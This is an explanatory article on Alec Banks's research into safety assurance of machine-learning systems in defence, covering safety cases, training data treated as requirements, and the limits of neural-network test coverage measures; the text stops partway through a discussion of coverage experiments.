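# Alec Banks on the safety assurance of machine learning and autonomy in defence

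## Alec Banks, his working groups and the problem of assuring learned software

Alec Banks is a scientist at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK Ministry of Defence's research agency. He works on safety assurance, which means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. He applies it to systems that contain machine-learning software, which learns its behaviour from examples (the training data) instead of following instructions written by a programmer. His profile, *Alec Banks*, on the website of RUSI, a London defence think tank, lists him as a Senior Principal Scientist with interests in dependable autonomy and the safety of defence systems.

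Banks wrote most of his published work on learned software with other people. The University of York's *Programme Fellows* lists him as a fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a York research programme that brought in people from industry, regulators and other universities, each with their own project. Two of his main co-authors, Rob Ashmore and Xingyu Zhao, held the same fellowship. Ashmore, also of Dstl, wrote a 2019 paper on training data with Banks. Zhao, whom York lists as a lecturer at the University of Liverpool, worked with Banks and Xiaowei Huang, also of Liverpool, on estimating how often a neural network will fail in use.

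Each of these papers carries a notice that its contents do not represent Ministry of Defence policy, so the views in it belong jointly to its authors.

The Ministry's own rules on AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a Joint Service Publication, or internal rulebook. The Ministry issued its first part, a directive, in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles from a 2022 policy statement: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Reliability is the closest to Banks's subject. AI also falls under the Ministry's general safety arrangements, including its "duty holders", named people who answer personally for risks to life. That system grew out of a 2009 report by Charles Haddon-Cave. A Cranfield University project, *Safe to operate itself safely*, for which the Royal Navy paid the tuition,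 examines whether the system suits AI. In *Autonomy programme*, Dstl commits itself to meaningful human control of any AI system. Neither RUSI nor York connects Banks with JSP 936, and his papers of 2019 to 2022 predate it.

### How engineers assure conventional software

An assurance argument is usually presented as a safety case. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, define this as a valid and comprehensible argument, supported by convincing evidence, that a given system meets its safety goals in a given environment. Because the case is specific to an environment, one made for a drone over an empty test range does not cover the same drone over a town.

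At the Safety-critical Systems Symposium of 2025, Richard Hawkins of the University of York argued that safety cases remain as important as ever but that practice is often poor, according to the SCSC Newsletter (2025). He cited the Nimrod Report, also known as the Haddon-Cave report, on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod and its crew of fourteen over Afghanistan in 2006. A team that sets out to show that its aircraft is safe will generally manage to do so, and Hawkins wanted people writing safety cases to look for ways the system might be unsafe.

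None of this is specific to machine learning, and a safety case can keep the same form when the software is learned. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written under contract to Dstl, provides a set of argument templates for that purpose. The difficulty lies in the evidence engineers can put into the argument.

For conventional software, much of that evidence comes from requirements. The usual example is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the US standards body RTCA published for civil aviation in December 2011. Developers using it start with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They then derive low-level requirements that are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code.

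For a landing gear warning, the high-level requirement might be that the software must alert the crew when the aircraft descends below 500 feet with the gear not locked down. This doesn't specify which altitude signal the software should read, how often it should read it, what it should do if two altimeters disagree, or how long the "locked" signal must be missing before the alarm sounds. The low-level requirements specify each of these details, and a programmer then writes a few lines of code for each one.

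A reviewer can now check a low-level requirement against the lines of code that implement it. The reviewer can also trace each requirement down through the whole structure to its code, and each piece of code back up to the requirement that justifies it, and treat any code without such a requirement as suspect.

Testers follow the same chain, deriving their tests from the requirements and then measuring test coverage, which is how much of the program's internal structure the tests have exercised. An unexercised branch means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that somebody wrote code that nobody asked for. The coverage required depends on how serious a failure could be. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level A they must also show that each condition inside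 a decision can change the outcome by itself.

This gives engineers confidence without decades of operating experience, because the confidence comes from a very large number of small checks, each simple enough for a person to understand. The checks show only that the code matches the requirements, so code that passes them will still be wrong if the requirements are wrong.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

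Suppose the job is to find pedestrians in camera images. The high-level requirement is easy to write, but developers can't refine it into something a programmer could code from, because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values in enough detail. If anybody did, there would be little reason to use machine learning. Instead, the developers collect images, label the pedestrians in them, and train a neural network. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations governed by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights until the network's answers on the training data come close to the labels.

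The finished product contains ordinary code that multiplies and adds, and this code can go through the ordinary process. But the network detects pedestrians only because of its weights, and the same code with other weights could recognise cats. There may be millions of weights, and a reviewer reading them would find no single one that corresponds to a requirement. Code coverage is also a much less useful measure for such a network, because one image may be enough to execute every line of the program.

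Learned software still has requirements. The UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club says in its guidance on autonomous systems (SCSC, 2022) that they are in the training data, which encodes what the algorithm should do as pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Ashmore and Banks developed the same idea in 2019. Because the encoding is implicit, stakeholders cannot review the requirements directly. They need a separate argument that the data is right for the desired behaviour.

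Such an argument can be harder to make than it looks, because the wording of a high-level requirement does not determine what the data set should contain. For example, SCSC suggests that an algorithm that has to recognise only British road signs could be more robust if its training data also included signs from continental Europe and the rest of the world. Labels can also conflict. If one member of a labelling team labels a person walking beside a bicycle as a pedestrian and another labels them as a cyclist, the data contains two contradictory requirements. A reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing the contradiction in a written specification, but probably would not notice it in a hundred thousand images.

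Ashmore had already tried to restate the old principles for this situation before he and Banks published on it. In 2013 Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly had set out "four plus one" principles of software safety, the second of which was that the intent of the safety requirements must survive each step of their breakdown into finer ones. Ashmore and Elizabeth Lennon replaced that principle in 2017. Their version, which SCSC reproduces, requires the detailed design to "embody the intent" of the safety requirements and no longer mentions the breakdown. The change is honest, but reviewers lose the guidance to check each step from one layer of requirements to the next, and the new wording leaves open how anyone would establish that a set of weights had met the goal.

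SCSC singles out silent failure, in which a learned classifier gets an input wrong but reports high confidence, so downstream systems have no sign of the error. Another worry is distribution shift, where the inputs in real use differ in some meaningful way from those in development. A programmer can write down the range of altitudes for which a landing-gear warning is valid, but a trained network's training data has to define both the safe domain and the desired behaviour, and it does so only implicitly.

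*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, an introductory guide from Dstl, says that autonomous vehicles had not become a routine sight on the roads because of a lack of confidence in how algorithms and systems will behave, especially in unexpected situations.

Established processes can still handle cameras, displays, power supplies and the software that cleans up data before training. SCSC judges that existing standards also deal adequately with much of the ordinary software and computing hardware around a learned algorithm. However, those standards do not provide a way to assure the learned part or to fit it safely into the rest of the system.

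### The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group

The Safety-Critical Systems Club is a professional network of engineers, academics and regulators, and it set up the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG) to fill this gap. Andrew Banks, Alexander and Ashmore (2018), in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, introduced the group at the Club's symposium in York that February. They sorted the open problems into three "difficulty horizons" and also named some proposed solutions that they considered invalid. (Andrew Banks is a different person from Alec.)

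Alexander (2018) drew up the group's terms of reference later that year in *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group* and explained why the group was formed. He wrote that current standards did not deal adequately with autonomous systems, and that the underlying problems looked similar across industries, so common answers seemed likely. The members would meet three or four times a year, revise their guidance annually, and continue until formal standards had caught up. SCSC explains that the group deliberately did not define "autonomous", to avoid long and uninformative debates, and worked from examples instead.

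The guidance is titled *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. The first version, from January 2019, dealt only with individual computations. The second, a year later, added two higher levels. The third, from January 2022, contains 44 objectives and draws on the experience of several projects that used the second.

| Level | Main concern | In a self-driving car | Objectives | An example |
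|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Preventing faults | Route planning | 19 | "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour." |
| Autonomy architecture | Tolerating faults | Sanity checks on the planned route | 11 | "Incorrect computation outputs are tolerated." |
| Platform | Setting requirements | The car as a whole | 14 | "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined." |

The middle level follows fairly directly from reviewers' inability to check a neural network piece by piece. They have to assume that the network will sometimes be wrong, so the system around it has to tolerate errors. SCSC gives silent failures as a significant reason for having objectives on tolerance. The guidance for a medical image classifier, for instance, mentions running several classifiers and checking the integrity of the image before classifying it.

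Assurance at the platform level catches problems that work on the algorithm cannot reveal. One objective at this level is for developers to identify and understand the parts of the environment that affect safety. SCSC gives fog as an example. A vehicle may carry several kinds of sensor so that one can cover for another, but if some of them work badly in fog, it loses that cover. The vehicle may still be safe, but a single failure would now make it unsafe.

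Each objective comes with a discussion and some optional techniques, rather than forming part of a checklist as in DO-178C. Words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" are common, and users must define them for their own case and defend the definition. For example, the objective on testing is that developers verify the algorithm "with an appropriate level of coverage", which leaves open how useful coverage is as a measure of testing for a neural network.

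The two documents also differ on less critical software. DO-178C applies fewer objectives to it, whereas SCSC expects users to address all of its objectives at every level of criticality and vary only the effort and the amount of evidence. Developers who do not use a plausible technique should record that and give their reasons, which have to be very strong for a highly critical system. This seems sensible for a young discipline in which nobody can yet say which techniques are enough, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever reviews the justification.

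SCSC wrote in 2022 that the guidance's objectives had a much stronger basis in theory than in practice and were not yet "proven through use". Project experience had led to only small changes by then: slightly clearer wording for the objective on acceptably safe behaviour, which made a neighbouring objective unnecessary, and some tidier terminology. Most of the support for the objectives came from comparing them with other frameworks and guidelines to see whether anything was missing. Such comparisons cannot show that systems built to the objectives have fewer accidents.

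SCSC published a fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), on 2 February 2024. The group moved the comparisons from the main document to a separate publication because, according to SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), it had by then established confidence in the content. A successor, the Safe AI Working Group under Alan Simpson, has since taken over the work. It began at the 2024 symposium, according to the SCSC Newsletter. Outside the Club, the University of York recommends the 2022 version as complementary reading in its own guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments.

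Alec Banks's part in this is unclear. The list of contributors at the end of the 2022 version includes Andrew Banks, of the software-testing company LDRA, and Rob Ashmore of Dstl, as does the list for earlier versions. Alec Banks is on neither list. SCSC's catalogue of its papers, which it describes as incomplete, includes the 2018 paper by Andrew Banks but nothing by Alec. A 2017 paper on assured reinforcement learning in the 2022 bibliography has an "A. Banks" as its fourth author, and the initial fits both men.

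His absence from the lists does not prove that he took no part, because the terms of reference that Alexander wrote let contributors and their employers ask the group to leave their names out, and a defence laboratory might have reason to ask. But that possibility is not evidence that he was a member, and it would be wrong to credit him with any of the guidance. The recorded link is through Ashmore, who contributed to the group's guidance and in 2019, the year of its first version, published with Alec Banks on the same problem of how to assure requirements that exist only as data.

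## Training data as requirements: the 2019 paper with Rob Ashmore

Banks and Ashmore's *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes that engineers treat a training set as the detailed requirements of a learned system, and sets out what they would then have to check. The short position paper appeared in the proceedings of SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. It contains one fictional example and no experiment.

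Banks and Ashmore begin by separating requirements for the learning algorithm, such as backpropagation (a standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights), from requirements for how the trained network should behave. They set the first kind aside because developers can handle them in the usual way. They hold that the second kind can only be general, because machine learning would arguably be inappropriate for a safety-related application if developers could specify its exact behaviour.

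### The "4+1" principles

To see how much this matters, they turn to Hawkins, Habli and Kelly's "4+1" principles, which distil what existing software safety standards have in common. In full, developers should:

- identify the safety requirements of the whole system (principle 1);
- preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down (principle 2);
- show that the finished software satisfies them (principle 3);
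- find and mitigate any hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces (principle 4);
- establish as much confidence in the software as its share of the system's risk calls for (principle 4+1).

Banks and Ashmore conclude that, with current practices, machine-learning developers can arguably satisfy only principles 1 and 4+1. Principle 2 is hard to satisfy because nobody can specify the network's exact behaviour in low-level requirements. Testers therefore have nothing exact to verify, which undermines principle 3. Principle 4 is hard to satisfy because analysts cannot predict the network's behaviour well enough to identify the hazards it might create.

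Principle 1 still holds because an aircraft must detect when it is on the ground, whatever kind of software it uses. Including principle 4+1 is surprising, since confidence in software normally comes from the work done under principles 2 to 4, and the paper gives no reason for it. The authors may have meant that developers can still determine how much confidence a role requires, and give the network a smaller role if they cannot achieve that confidence.

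One way to do that is containment, in which a monitor or an alternative controller elsewhere in the system limits what the network can do. Banks and Ashmore accept that this may resolve some of the problems but warn that it could also cancel the benefit of using machine learning. For example, engineers could easily verify a monitor that rejects the answer "landed" whenever the airspeed is far too high. But to catch every dangerous error, the monitor would need a complete written rule for when an aircraft has landed, and the designers used machine learning because they had no such rule.

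Banks and Ashmore then focus on principle 2, the step from high-level to low-level requirements. Because the training data determines what the network does, they propose treating the data as "an abstract form of the LLR", or low-level requirements. Reviewers could then ask the same questions about the data that they already ask about written requirements.

### From seven checks to nine areas

Under DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, reviewers check that low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, are accurate and consistent, suit the computer that will run the software in use, are verifiable, conform to standards, are traceable, and are algorithmically correct. Some of these seven checks make little sense for a collection of examples, so Banks and Ashmore replace them with nine areas in which developers need confidence.

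| Area | The training data... | Corresponding DO-178C check |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | relates to the intent of the high-level requirements | Traceable; algorithmically correct |
| D2 | does not contain bias | Algorithmically correct |
| D3 | is sufficient | Complies with high-level requirements |
| D4 | is correct in form and meaning | Accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct |
| D5 | covers both normal and abnormal conditions | Complies with high-level requirements |
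| D6 | is self-consistent | Accurate and consistent |
| D7 | conforms to standards | Conforms to standards |
| D8 | suits the target computer | Suits the target computer |
| D9 | is verifiable | Verifiable |

Compliance shows why the list had to grow. A reviewer can judge whether a written low-level requirement complies by comparing it with the high-level one. A single recorded landing can't be judged this way, because compliance is a property of the whole data set. The reviewer has to ask whether the set is large and varied enough (D3) and whether it includes abnormal conditions such as sensor faults (D5).

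The check for accuracy and consistency also splits into whether each record is correct (D4) and whether the records contradict one another (D6). Algorithmic correctness is harder to carry over, since a data set contains no formula to inspect. Banks and Ashmore link it to D1, D2 and D4, presumably because a network will learn the wrong rule from data that misses the intent, is biased or contains errors. They do not explain the individual entries, and some are debatable. For instance, D1 is about the intent of the high-level requirements, yet they do not link it to compliance with those requirements.

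The authors say the nine areas appear to be necessary, but do not claim they are sufficient, because every old check has at least one area beside it in the table. This shows only that the areas cover all the old checks. An area is shown to be necessary if removing it leaves a check uncovered, which happens only with D1, D7, D8 and D9. The other five areas (bias, sufficiency, correctness, abnormal conditions and self-consistency) share all their checks with other areas, and they have the most to do with learning from data. They may still be necessary, since two areas could each cover half of a check, but the case for them has to come from examples.

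### The landing detector

Banks and Ashmore use the example of a medium-sized unmanned aircraft that has to detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. They rule out using the conventional solution, a weight-on-wheels switch on the undercarriage, on such a surface.

In a blog post for York, *The importance of intent* (2019), Ashmore explained why the switch is not simple even on an ordinary runway. If thrust reversers must work only on the ground, engineers might fit two switches and require a signal from both, but one could be damaged. They could then also accept one switch plus a spinning wheel, but a crosswind can put the weight on one side of the aircraft, and on a wet runway the wheels may aquaplane instead of turning. Ashmore's advice for machine learning is to list such cases and ask how the training data represents each one and how the verification deals with it. This advice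 is more practical than anything in the 2019 paper on how to check D1.

In the paper's example, a neural network receives four inputs: vertical and horizontal acceleration from the inertial navigation system, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed from the air data computer. It has to classify the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. For training data, the developers record a light aircraft landing on various surfaces and in a range of conditions. Cost and practicality keep the number of recordings small, and few if any pilots would land with systems deliberately set to fail. The developers therefore use a generative tool to produce a larger data set from the recordings, and train the network on that.

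The synthetic data makes several of the nine areas harder to satisfy. Recorded landings are obviously related to the requirement, apart from a few outliers that need a closer look, but showing that generated landings are related to it requires detailed knowledge of both the unmanned aircraft and the tool. Bias is also likely, because the weather will vary less during the recordings than in service, and the tool can amplify any existing imbalance. Banks and Ashmore acknowledge that bias is difficult to detect in data and point to methods for finding it in the trained network instead. Simple software can check the format and range of the values, but it is harder to establish that their distribution matches the real world, or that nobody has poisoned the data by altering a small fraction of it.

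The data can still be too sparse however many landings the tool generates. If there is no data for some kind of weather, the operator may have to keep the aircraft out of it until the developers have collected some. This is one of the paper's most useful suggestions, because it turns a gap in the data into a restriction that can be stated in a safety case.

For abnormal conditions, Banks and Ashmore assume it is reasonable to expect that any one of the four inputs could fail at any time. The training data should therefore include landings in which the altimeter reads 100 ft while every other sensor indicates a landing. They consider it unreasonable to cover three simultaneous failures. Synthetic data is very helpful here because real examples may be dangerous to collect.

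A very smooth landing on a wet surface can create a self-consistency problem. Stray reflections may give the laser altimeter a high reading while both accelerations stay low, so the inputs look like flight even though the sample is correctly labelled "landing". If the data contains many such cases, the network may be unable to separate the two classes, and the designers may need to add another sensor.

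The case also shows a weakness in how the authors treat failures. Three of the four inputs are now misleading, a number the authors had dismissed as unreasonable, although nothing on the aircraft has broken. Counting independent sensor failures is a sensible way to limit the work in conventional design, but it misses single causes, such as water on the ground, that make several inputs misleading at once. Adding failure cases can also make the classes harder to separate. The more landings the network is trained on with a reading of 100 ft, the less it can rely on height during a genuine approach at 100 ft.

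The authors regard standards, the target computer and verifiability (D7 to D9) as unchanged from conventional software and do not discuss them in detail. They immediately qualify this for verifiability, because training data is meant to produce general behaviour and direct verification may not be possible. This is a large concession, because principle 3 depends on verification.

### What the data leaves undecided

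A network's behaviour depends on the learning algorithm and the network's structure as well as the training data. This is the weakest point in the comparison between training data and low-level requirements, and Banks and Ashmore mention it but do not pursue it. Programs written to the same low-level requirements should behave alike wherever those requirements apply, but two networks trained on the same landings can give the same outputs for all of them and different outputs for the next one.

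Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, treat this as a normal part of development. In their worked example, a road-sign detector, the developers train many candidate networks, which differ because training involves chance. Several meet the safety requirements, and the developers choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. Even with a data set that passed all nine checks, developers would still have to choose a network, and a poor choice could be unsafe.

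According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Vincent Aravantinos and Frederik Diehl had proposed in 2018 to replace low-level requirements with the network architecture and learning configuration as well as the training data. This deals better with the objection, although reviewers still cannot infer a network's behaviour from its architecture. Shahbeigi and Hawkins think the proposal needs more detail before anyone can judge whether it is usable.

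The paper also gives no measures for the nine areas, so a developer cannot learn from it how many wet landings are "sufficient". Banks and Ashmore call the areas a bare minimum, say that a comprehensive set of tools still has to be developed, and invite other safety researchers to test and extend the list.

### Later guidance on training data

In May 2019, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson published a survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. They also start from the idea that data encodes requirements, but they ask for four properties: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. They distinguish conditions in the environment, such as a fly on a camera lens, from faults in the system, such as a cracked lens. Two of the open challenges they list would apply directly to the landing detector: showing that synthetic data suits the real operating domain, and finding verifiable ways to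 generate data for system failures.

The four properties became part of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method the University of York first published in 2021. Paterson and colleagues describe its current form. Each of its six stages, from defining the scope of the safety claim to deploying the model, produces part of a safety case, and the third stage covers data.

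In the road-sign example, one safety requirement is that the detector must correctly find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. The developers derive written requirements for the data from this and similar requirements. Every box that a labeller draws must contain the whole sign, even if something partly hides it, and the images must cover each viable combination of listed conditions such as rain, fog and glare. When the developers find too few images with heavy rain, they add synthetic ones.

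Banks and Ashmore use the data itself as the low-level requirements, so reviewers have nothing written between a general aim and thousands of examples. AMLAS improves on the 2019 scheme by adding written data requirements that reviewers can read and then check against the data. These requirements can still be wrong. In the example, the developers remove German road signs from a data set for British roads, which is questionable given the Safety-Critical Systems Club's point about foreign signs. AMLAS requires a report justifying the data requirements, but Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the four properties from a safety perspective among their open questions.

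The 2022 version of the Club's guidance has four objectives for training data, numbered COM1-1 to COM1-4. Developers should acquire and control the data appropriately, avoid introducing errors in pre-processing, make sure the data captures the required behaviour, and protect against distribution shift. COM1-3, on capturing behaviour, is the closest to the 2019 paper's central idea. COM1-1 and COM1-2 cover matters that Banks and Ashmore left outside their nine areas as "meta-considerations", including the source of the data, its control and the amount of pre-processing. For pre-processing software, the Club suggests borrowing from the way aviation qualifies development tools that could introduce errors into a product.

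The areas line up only roughly with the later guidance:

| 2019 area | AMLAS | SCSC guidance (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (D1) | Relevance | COM1-3 |
| Bias (D2) | Completeness and balance | Mainly under measuring performance |
| Sufficiency (D3) | Completeness and balance | COM1-3 |
| Correctness (D4) | Accuracy | COM1-1 and COM1-2 |
| Abnormal conditions (D5) | Completeness, mainly for the environment | COM1-3, as rare situations |
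| Self-consistency (D6) | Partly, as accurate labelling | Partly, as uncertainty about labels |
| Standards (D7) | No separate criterion | No separate objective |
| Target computer (D8) | Deployment stage | Hardware objectives |
| Verifiability (D9) | Verification stage | Testing objectives |

The main addition is distribution shift, which SCSC wants developers to be able to detect in service. AMLAS also includes monitoring after deployment, whereas the 2019 paper deals with data before deployment, apart from its suggestion to restrict where the aircraft flies. SCSC and AMLAS also cover the choice of model, which the nine areas leave out. SCSC expects developers to justify the type of algorithm and its settings, and AMLAS has a separate stage for model learning.

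The newer guidance covers self-consistency least well. Both AMLAS and COM1 deal with labellers who make mistakes or disagree, but the smooth wet landing has a correct label and accurate records of what the sensors reported. Neither the four properties in AMLAS nor the COM1 objectives clearly prompt developers to look for such cases, so the older list is better on this point.

For the 2025 Safety-critical Systems Symposium, Shahbeigi and Hawkins surveyed research on safety requirements for machine learning. They object that researchers often ask for data to be correct, sufficient and consistent, although these terms are subjective without something to compare the data against. That criticism applies to D3, D4 and D6. They found only one attempt to supply a benchmark, by Hamed Barzamini and Mona Rahimi in 2022, who collect the concepts that matter in a domain and measure how many of them a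 data set covers. The survey also reports an experiment on label consistency, in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with only 81% of their own earlier labels.

The survey found few concrete solutions for tracing a requirement through to a trained model, the problem Banks and Ashmore set out to solve. Later that year, Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins, Burton and colleagues (2025), who also wrote the survey, published *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, which covers automated lane centring in cars. The paper still describes specifying traceable requirements as one of the most significant challenges in assuring such systems.

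By then the general idea was familiar. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023), a paper on autonomous vehicles, lists "data as requirements" as one option alongside natural language, user stories and formal specification. The later guidance should not be credited to Banks's 2019 paper with Ashmore, which is missing from the bibliographies of the 2019 survey by Ashmore and colleagues, the Club's 2022 guidance, the 2025 account of AMLAS and the 2025 survey. The documented influence on AMLAS is Ashmore's survey with Calinescu and Paterson.

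These bibliographies do include other work by Banks. SCSC cites his 2021 paper with Ashmore on test coverage, and Paterson and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on reliability that he co-wrote. Ashmore and colleagues give the full name of the fourth author of the 2017 paper on assured reinforcement learning as Alec Banks, so the "A. Banks" in SCSC's entry for that paper is not Andrew Banks.

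## What test coverage can show about a neural network: the 2021 paper

Two years after their paper on training data, Ashmore and Banks published *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (2021), which examines whether test coverage can give engineers the same confidence in a neural network as it does in ordinary software. They conclude that current measures cannot do this but have other uses.

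### What a gap means in an ordinary program

The usual name for deriving tests from requirements and then measuring their coverage is requirements-based testing. Suppose that the program for the landing gear warning is:

```
alarm = (height < 500) and (not gear_locked)
if maintenance_mode:
    alarm = False
```

The requirement is that the alarm sounds below 500 feet if the gear is not locked. A tester writes four tests from it, one for each combination of high or low and locked or unlocked. All four pass, but the last line never runs, because no test switches on maintenance mode.

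Ashmore and Banks give three possible explanations for such a gap. The requirements may be incomplete. For example, the ground crew may need to silence the alarm while the aircraft is on jacks, but nobody wrote that down. The program may contain unnecessary behaviour, such as a line that a programmer added while debugging and forgot to remove. Or the tester may have missed a requirement for maintenance mode. An engineer can usually find out which by asking the programmer. In the debugging case, the engineer will have found a line that could silence the alarm in flight.

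Ashmore and Banks accept that full coverage does not guarantee error-free code. If the requirements and the code both fail to account for a frozen altimeter, there is no unexecuted line to reveal the omission. Combined with tests based on requirements, though, full coverage gives confidence that the requirements describe both what the software does and what it does not do.

This works only if the program's behaviour follows its structure closely. For example, one line of code might look up a value in a table of a thousand entries. A single test would execute that line but check only one entry. Ashmore and Banks say engineers should write a specific requirement for any behaviour that depends so strongly on data.

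### From lines of code to neurons

A neural network is an extreme case of the look-up table, since nearly all its behaviour is in its weights. Researchers therefore chose to count neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is a small unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes the result through a simple function. In 2017 Pei and colleagues introduced the testing tool DeepXplore and with it neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test.

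*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the measure with a network of six neurons whose outputs are scaled to between 0 and 1. Four of the six count as active at a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%, but only one does at a threshold of 0.75, which reduces coverage to 17%.

A low threshold makes the measure very easy to satisfy. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) objects that a few training inputs can achieve 100% neuron coverage. Researchers proposed stricter measures, first for single neurons, then for groups within a layer, and finally for the effect of one layer on the next.

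| Measure | What the tests have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push each neuron's output above a threshold |
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of k sections of the range that a neuron's output had on the training data |
| Boundary coverage | Push each neuron's output below and above that range |
| Strong activation coverage | Push each neuron's output above that range |
| Top-k coverage | Make each neuron one of the k most active in its layer |
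| Sign-sign coverage | Show that a change of sign in one neuron can change the sign of a neuron in the next layer |

Ashmore worked on sign-sign coverage with Youcheng Sun, Xiaowei Huang and three others. Sign-sign coverage adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), DO-178C's level A rule that each condition must change a decision by itself. For a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, the tester needs two inputs between which the earlier neuron changes sign, every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign, and the later neuron changes sign. This isolates the earlier neuron less strictly than MC/DC isolates a condition in a program, because the other neurons' values can still shift without changing sign. The measure also takes a lot of computation, because a set of 1,000 tests contains 499,500 pairs to compare.

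### Why the analogy fails

Ashmore and Banks name four conditions that make coverage work for ordinary software and conclude that none of them holds for neural networks.

Two of the conditions concern requirements. Ordinary software has a complete set of requirements, which engineers can break down so that passing many unit tests gives confidence in the software as a whole. Networks solve what Ashmore and Banks call "open" problems, which have no complete set of requirements, and any breakdown of the requirements does not reach the level of code.

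The link between structure and behaviour is indirect and poorly understood, and I think this condition matters most. If one neuron in a pedestrian detector has never exceeded its threshold in testing, it might respond to a kind of image that the tests lack, contribute to many answers at a low level, or do nothing useful. No programmer put it there for a purpose that the tester could ask about, so the tester cannot use the three explanations for a gap in ordinary code to decide what to do next.

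Neuron coverage, unlike statement coverage, has an adjustable threshold that determines whether the neuron counts as a gap. When Harel-Canada and colleagues measured eight networks on unaltered test images, average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

Retraining a neural network to fix a fault can change every weight, so testers then have to measure the activations again. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compare retraining with fixing a bug in a program, but a bug fix may change only one line.

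In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a 2024 poster from the US standards institute NIST and Virginia Tech, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues likewise hold that MC/DC does not fit neural networks, because the input is what matters. They ask what perfect structural coverage of the code would show about how a network responds to rare inputs.

The last condition is that testers can measure coverage efficiently. Highly optimised hardware may not expose the activations of individual neurons. This is a practical obstacle and the least serious of the four, since developers could record activations on an ordinary computer. They would then have to show that the network behaves the same way on the hardware used in service.

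### Other ways to meet the same aims

In ordinary software, test coverage is meant to show that the software satisfies its requirements and that the requirements cover its behaviour. Ashmore and Banks list techniques that partly meet each of these aims for a neural network.

For the first, they cite work on robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. They also cite their own 2019 paper as a disciplined approach to requirements, and a method of training networks with logical constraints built in. Another technique passes a whole region of possible inputs through the network at once and calculates bounds on the output. This can prove things that no finite set of tests could, such as that no small change in brightness will alter the answer for a given image. Somebody must still state the property exactly, which nobody can do for a property like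 "detects pedestrians".

For the second aim, they suggest tests that cover four kinds of input: everything the network could receive, what it will receive in operation, what it receives when something fails, and what an adversary might send. They also cite tools that infer formal properties from a trained network. A reviewer could then compare those properties with the requirements.

Finally, they suggest detecting and removing backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger that an attacker has planted. A backdoor is the closest equivalent to the forgotten line in the alarm program, because nobody legitimately asked for it. However, a search for planted triggers may miss unwanted behaviour that the network learned from ordinary data.

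### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

Several experiments bear on whether a high coverage figure indicates a good set of tests, even if nobody can interpret the gaps.

In early studies, researchers added adversarial inputs to a test set, saw coverage rise, and concluded that coverage reflected the power to reveal errors. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) showed that this inference was flawed, because adding ordinary inputs can also raise coverage. On one image classifier, 5,000 ordinary images gave 58.5% k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

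They then compared test sets of the same size. For each of nine pairings of a dataset with a network, they built hundreds of sets with a random share of adversarial inputs, and checked whether sets with a larger share tended to have higher coverage. In sets of 1,000 inputs, k-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with that share in only 3% of cases, and a negative one in 45%. Strong activation coverage did best of the five neuron measures they studied, with at least a moderate positive correlation in 17% of cases. They left measures inspired by MC/DC, such as sign-sign coverage, out of the main study because of the computing time they needed, so these results are little evidence about the measure Ashmore helped to develop.

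Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage deliberately. They added a second objective to two standard methods for generating adversarial images, to make them activate neurons more evenly. Using eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered cars, they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, for each combination of network, method and threshold, using four thresholds.

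Only 2 of the 64 combinations showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Both strong positive correlations came from the same ten-layer digit network under the same attack method, and a five-layer network for the same task showed weak negative correlations in the matching cases. Higher coverage also tended to come with less natural images.

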